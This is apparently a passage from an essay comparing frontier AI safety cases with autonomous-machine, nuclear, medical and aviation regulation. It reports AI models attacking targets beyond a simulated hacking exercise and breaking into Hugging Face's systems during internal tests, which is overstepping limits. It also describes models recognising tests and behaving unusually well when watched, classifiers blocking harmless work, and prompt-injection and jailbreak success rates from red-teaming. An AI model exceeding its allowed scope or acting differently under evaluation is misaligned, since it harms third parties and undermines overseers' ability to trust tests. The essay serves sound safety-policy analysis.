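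Developers can reply that they are able to narrow a particular deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model that the company released in two forms in September. Claude Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted people and organisations, while the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, has classifiers that intercept requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. On most interfaces, an older model answers the cybersecurity requests that the classifiers flag, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like the older model on those tasks. However, the classifiers still block some harmless work.

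Written instructions can also narrow a deployment, though less reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. With no instruction on whether the internet was off limits, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. With instructions that more explicitly ruled out the internet, it still did so in 2 of 500. The rate fell thirtyfold, but a manufacturer would not ship a truck that left its geofenced area once in 250 trips.

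### Stopping a truck and withdrawing a model

A stopped truck usually threatens nobody, but a developer can't stop a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can copy and run them. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month later, the developer can't recall the copies, and people running them can leave out the developer's safety classifiers.

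Developers can withdraw models that run only on servers they control. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after an export control directive from the US Department of Commerce. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored access on 1 July, about three weeks later. This shows that even a leading model can be taken off the market and returned. But because the suspension followed a government order, it is weak evidence of how quickly a company would withdraw a profitable model because of its own doubts.

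Withdrawal doesn't undo earlier harm, since weapon instructions that someone has saved remain usable. An abrupt stop can also do damage, as when emergency braking sent one truck sliding into a bank. An agent that stops halfway through moving patient records between two databases may leave both incomplete. Its safe state would have to be something like finishing or reversing the current step and then stopping.

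There is no equally good reply for published weights, because the developer can't withdraw them. It could at least run the model on its own servers for some months first, to gather field evidence while it can still withdraw the model. Theft has much the same effect as publication, so OpenAI protects its ability to stop Astra, as well as its trade secrets, when it encrypts its saved copies of the model.

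### People who want the safeguards to fail

Someone who wants an AI's help with a weapon is looking for gaps in its safeguards, while the mechanic on the ramp isn't trying to find the one posture that the detector misses.

Suppose a safeguard fails on 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. A person who tries 1,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. They can then reuse that request and post it online, which makes the 1 in 1,000 figure a poor guide to how often the safeguard will fail.

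Developers have started to report results that account for repeated attempts. OpenAI reports tests by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. An attacker with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded at least once an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally hard, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed against Astra about 45% of the time. The true figure could be lower, because attacks may never work in some scenarios, or higher, because real attackers learn from their failures.

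Machine makers also have to consider attackers. The NSW Resources Regulator lists cybersecurity among the 15 topics mines should consider in their risk assessments for autonomous machines. Someone who took over a truck's controls could drive it at a person, and a calculated failure rate for the brakes would not cover that risk. But Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. The machine industry therefore has no well-tested combined method for AI developers to adopt.

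A public model is also easier to access than a mine's truck. Someone who wants to misuse the model can open an account, but attacking the truck requires breaking into a network that the mine can isolate from the internet.

The effort an attack requires would be a better measure than a failure rate. Makers of safes already measure security this way. A safe with the American TL-30 rating has withstood skilled testers with tools for 30 minutes of working time. A developer could state how many hours experts spent looking for a jailbreak and what they found, then repeat the test as attackers improve.

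### Tests that a model recognises

Truck models stay in production for years, so their running hours accumulate. Anthropic, by contrast, released Fable 5.1 only two months after it restored access to Fable 5. The company acknowledges that it had somewhat weaker evidence about whether the new model behaves as intended, because staff had used it less than its predecessor.

AI developers can make up some of the difference by gathering evidence faster, but that doesn't help much with harm that takes a year to appear, such as a weapons project.

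More troublingly, a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would typically rate the test as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best.

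This result shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they act on it. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's finding that this 2025 model would "generally behave unusually well" after noticing a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5 took fewer covert actions when it mentioned being tested, but *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* attributes that link to differences between the test environments. Stronger evidence that recognition can affect behaviour comes from experiments cited by Li and colleagues, in which researchers altered a model's internal signals of test awareness and its safety-related behaviour changed.

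If a model recognizes that it is being tested, its behavior could mislead testers in either direction. It might behave well because it expects someone to check, or recklessly because it concludes that nothing around it is real. The AI Security Institute couldn't tell how much Astra's attacks depended on its suspicion that the exercise was a simulation. In earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they exceeded their limits.

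The car industry has had a cruder version of this problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and to run their pollution controls fully only during those tests. Investigators could find that behaviour in the software because engineers had written it, but nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. European approval of new cars now includes emissions tests on the road.

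Developers can take a similar step by building tests from real work. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks with Astra, using simulated tool responses. When another model compared each replay with the original, it picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original records, which came from several models. Realistic tests seem to reduce the problem but not remove it.

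### Applying ALARP to human extinction

The NSW Resources Regulator assumes that a truck hitting a person would cause one death at worst, or several if it hit a group. Some researchers and developers think advanced AI could cause human extinction. Feakins and colleagues observe that even a negligible chance of such a catastrophe makes the severity look infinite. They suggest addressing this problem with the ALARP principle, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable".

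ALARP does give a finite answer. About 8 billion people are alive, so cutting the probability of extinction by one in a million averts 8,000 expected deaths. At a rounded £2 million each:

8,000 × £2 million = £16 billion

With a disproportion factor of 10, a developer would have to spend up to £160 billion on a safeguard with that effect. But the answer depends almost entirely on the probability:

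| Cut in the probability of extinction | Expected deaths averted | Value at £2 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | £1.6 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | £16 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | £16 million |

Nobody can measure which row applies, because there is no accident record and no way to run the trial twice. In the mine example, even a fivefold difference was enough to change the decision about the sensors.

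Anthropic rates its risk in words rather than numbers. In August 2026, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. Anthropic was candid about this, but one reader might take "low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million. If the harm were extinction, removing the risk would be worth a thousand times more on the first reading than on the second.

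Calculating when a safeguard becomes compulsory, as with the sensors, is much less useful for frontier AI. A £1 billion safeguard is worth its cost if it cuts the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 16 million. If safeguards are required unless their cost exceeds 10 times their benefit, the threshold falls to 1 in 160 million.

No developer could show that a safeguard's effect was smaller than that. Because ALARP puts the burden of proof on the company, it would make almost any £1 billion safeguard compulsory, even one that does nothing. To avoid this, someone would first have to show good reason to think the safeguard works.

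HSE's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, doesn't settle what risk of extinction is acceptable either. An extinction risk at that level would mean 800,000 expected deaths a year and about a 1% chance of extinction each century. The limit applies to the risk to one person, and HSE considers separately how many people could die together. The 800,000 figure also excludes everyone who would otherwise have been born later.

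### Thresholds, precaution, or cost and benefit

The difficulty with the sum affects three views of how to regulate AI. Some people want fixed thresholds, which would stop a developer from adjusting its standard to suit a finished model. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the public should deliberate on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, because neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves should set them. It reported in April that no major jurisdiction had done this.

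A limit on the probability of extinction would be unenforceable because nobody could show whether a model met it. Fixed limits are more useful for things people can measure, such as a model's capabilities, the effort a jailbreak takes or the rate of ordinary failures. The public could still debate how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and experts could use the answer to set capability thresholds, though they would have to rely on judgement to translate one into the other.

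Supporters of precaution would hold back a model until its developer has shown that it is safe. A cost-benefit calculation seems to support this, because even a tiny reduction in the risk justifies enormous spending. But waiting can also lead to deaths, and *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) warns that too much pessimism blocks technology that could benefit society.

Suppose a new model would speed up medical research enough to save 100,000 lives a year. A six-week delay would lead to about 11,500 deaths that the model could have prevented. To save as many lives in expectation, the delay would have to cut the probability of human extinction by about 1.4 in a million, and nobody can show whether it does. The case for precaution is therefore strongest when waiting does little harm or the decision is irreversible, as it is when a developer publishes a model's weights.

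People who want to keep weighing costs and benefits can drop the extinction calculation and still use ALARP. Fraser and Bello y Villarino favour "contextual, qualitative, normative considerations of cost and benefit". A regulator can still compare developers' monitoring, for example, with good practice without knowing the probability of extinction.

This seems the most usable part of ALARP for catastrophic risks. But it can't show whether the industry's best practice is good enough, which is what worries people who want thresholds or precaution.

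### Consent, and risk before release

Workers in an autonomous mine know about the trucks, receive training and are paid to be there. Most people a frontier model could harm never agreed to the risk, and many have never used the model.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the question "How safe is safe enough?" to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who developed early methods of risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr also argued that people accept far greater risks from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. For a similar reason, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets a limit on risk to the public that is ten times as strict as its limit for workers.

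Driverless machines can also endanger people who never agreed to the risk, such as a walker on an English footpath or a child at the edge of a field. But a tractor endangers only people near it, while an AI model could affect people in countries that had no say in its release. A legislature can accept a risk on behalf of its own citizens, as it does when it lets aircraft fly over their houses, but not on behalf of people in other countries.

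A frontier model can also cause harm outside the company before it is released. A prototype truck can injure a tester on a proving ground, but it can't easily leave the site. OpenAI's models were still in internal tests when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, so a decision about public release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. Before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, it had to pass tests and go through a period of restricted deployment. The company also monitors all work in which Astra uses tools, and it paused work that didn't meet the new requirements.

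Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not merely because the test flights didn't end in crashes. The preliminary and interim safety cases in the mining guidance partly address this criticism. An AI developer could write a safety case before training a model and update it before staff start using the model, with someone able to refuse approval each time.

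### Differences of kind and of degree

These differences can be sorted by whether more of the manufacturer's existing method would solve the problem. Narrower deployments would help with the range of uses, earlier approvals with risk inside the company, faster testing with frequent new versions, and wider consultation with consent. These differences are mostly ones of degree, however large, and so is the difference in stopping a hosted model.

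Some problems with frontier AI differ in kind from those that manufacturers of autonomous machines face. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can apply the controls that would stop it, so improving those controls doesn't help. Attackers who adapt and models that recognise tests both undermine the assumption that behaviour in a fair sample of tests predicts behaviour in use, and a larger sample doesn't restore it. If a model caused human extinction, nobody would be left to investigate and correct the next safety case.

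But the machine industry's own method is less sound than this contrast suggests. Its standards are already hard to apply to learned person detectors, so the Global Mining Guidelines Group relies on independent controls.

That response also works for frontier AI when the control is simpler than the model. Withholding a password from an agent is one example. It works less well when the control is another learned model, as many classifiers and monitors are, because both models may fail on the same unusual input.

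### Nuclear power, medicines and aviation

Other industries have more experience than truck makers with some of these problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI in its potential for catastrophe. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for radiological damage from an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry.

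An AI developer couldn't pay for a global catastrophe, just as a reactor operator couldn't pay for a major accident, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter the developer too little. This is a good argument for outside inspection before a company runs a dangerous model, even internally. The comparison is weaker on control, because a reactor is a large object in a known place, while a thief could copy a model onto a hard drive.

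Medicines are a better comparison for frontier AI's breadth of use. Doctors prescribe a drug to people who differ from the patients in its trials, sometimes for conditions the maker never tested. Regulators therefore require staged trials and continue to watch for side effects after approval.

Medical regulators also consider how many people are exposed, which a performance level leaves out. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration looks at the likelihood of a malfunction, the likelihood of harm to a patient and the number of patients exposed, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Suppose 50 million people each ask a model one question about a dose every year. It gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 answers, and one in 100 people who receive such advice comes to harm:

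50,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/100 = 5 people a year

People may behave differently when they know which treatment they are getting, so medical researchers often don't tell them. Developers apply the same idea to a model when they disguise a test as ordinary work. But a patient usually agrees to take a drug, whereas a model can help someone attack the computer of a third person who may not have agreed to that risk.

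Aviation is the closest model for setting public targets and learning from accidents. Its target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours came from expert consensus, and *Bounding the Black Box* recommends a comparable process for AI. Independent investigators also publish detailed accident reports that other manufacturers can use. That number wouldn't transfer to AI, because aircraft engineers have decades of accident records and work with many parts whose failures are well understood.

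Aviation also keeps deliberate attacks out of that number. Airports and airlines deal with hijackers through a separate security system. AI developers would probably do better to report resistance to misuse separately from the rate of accidental failures.
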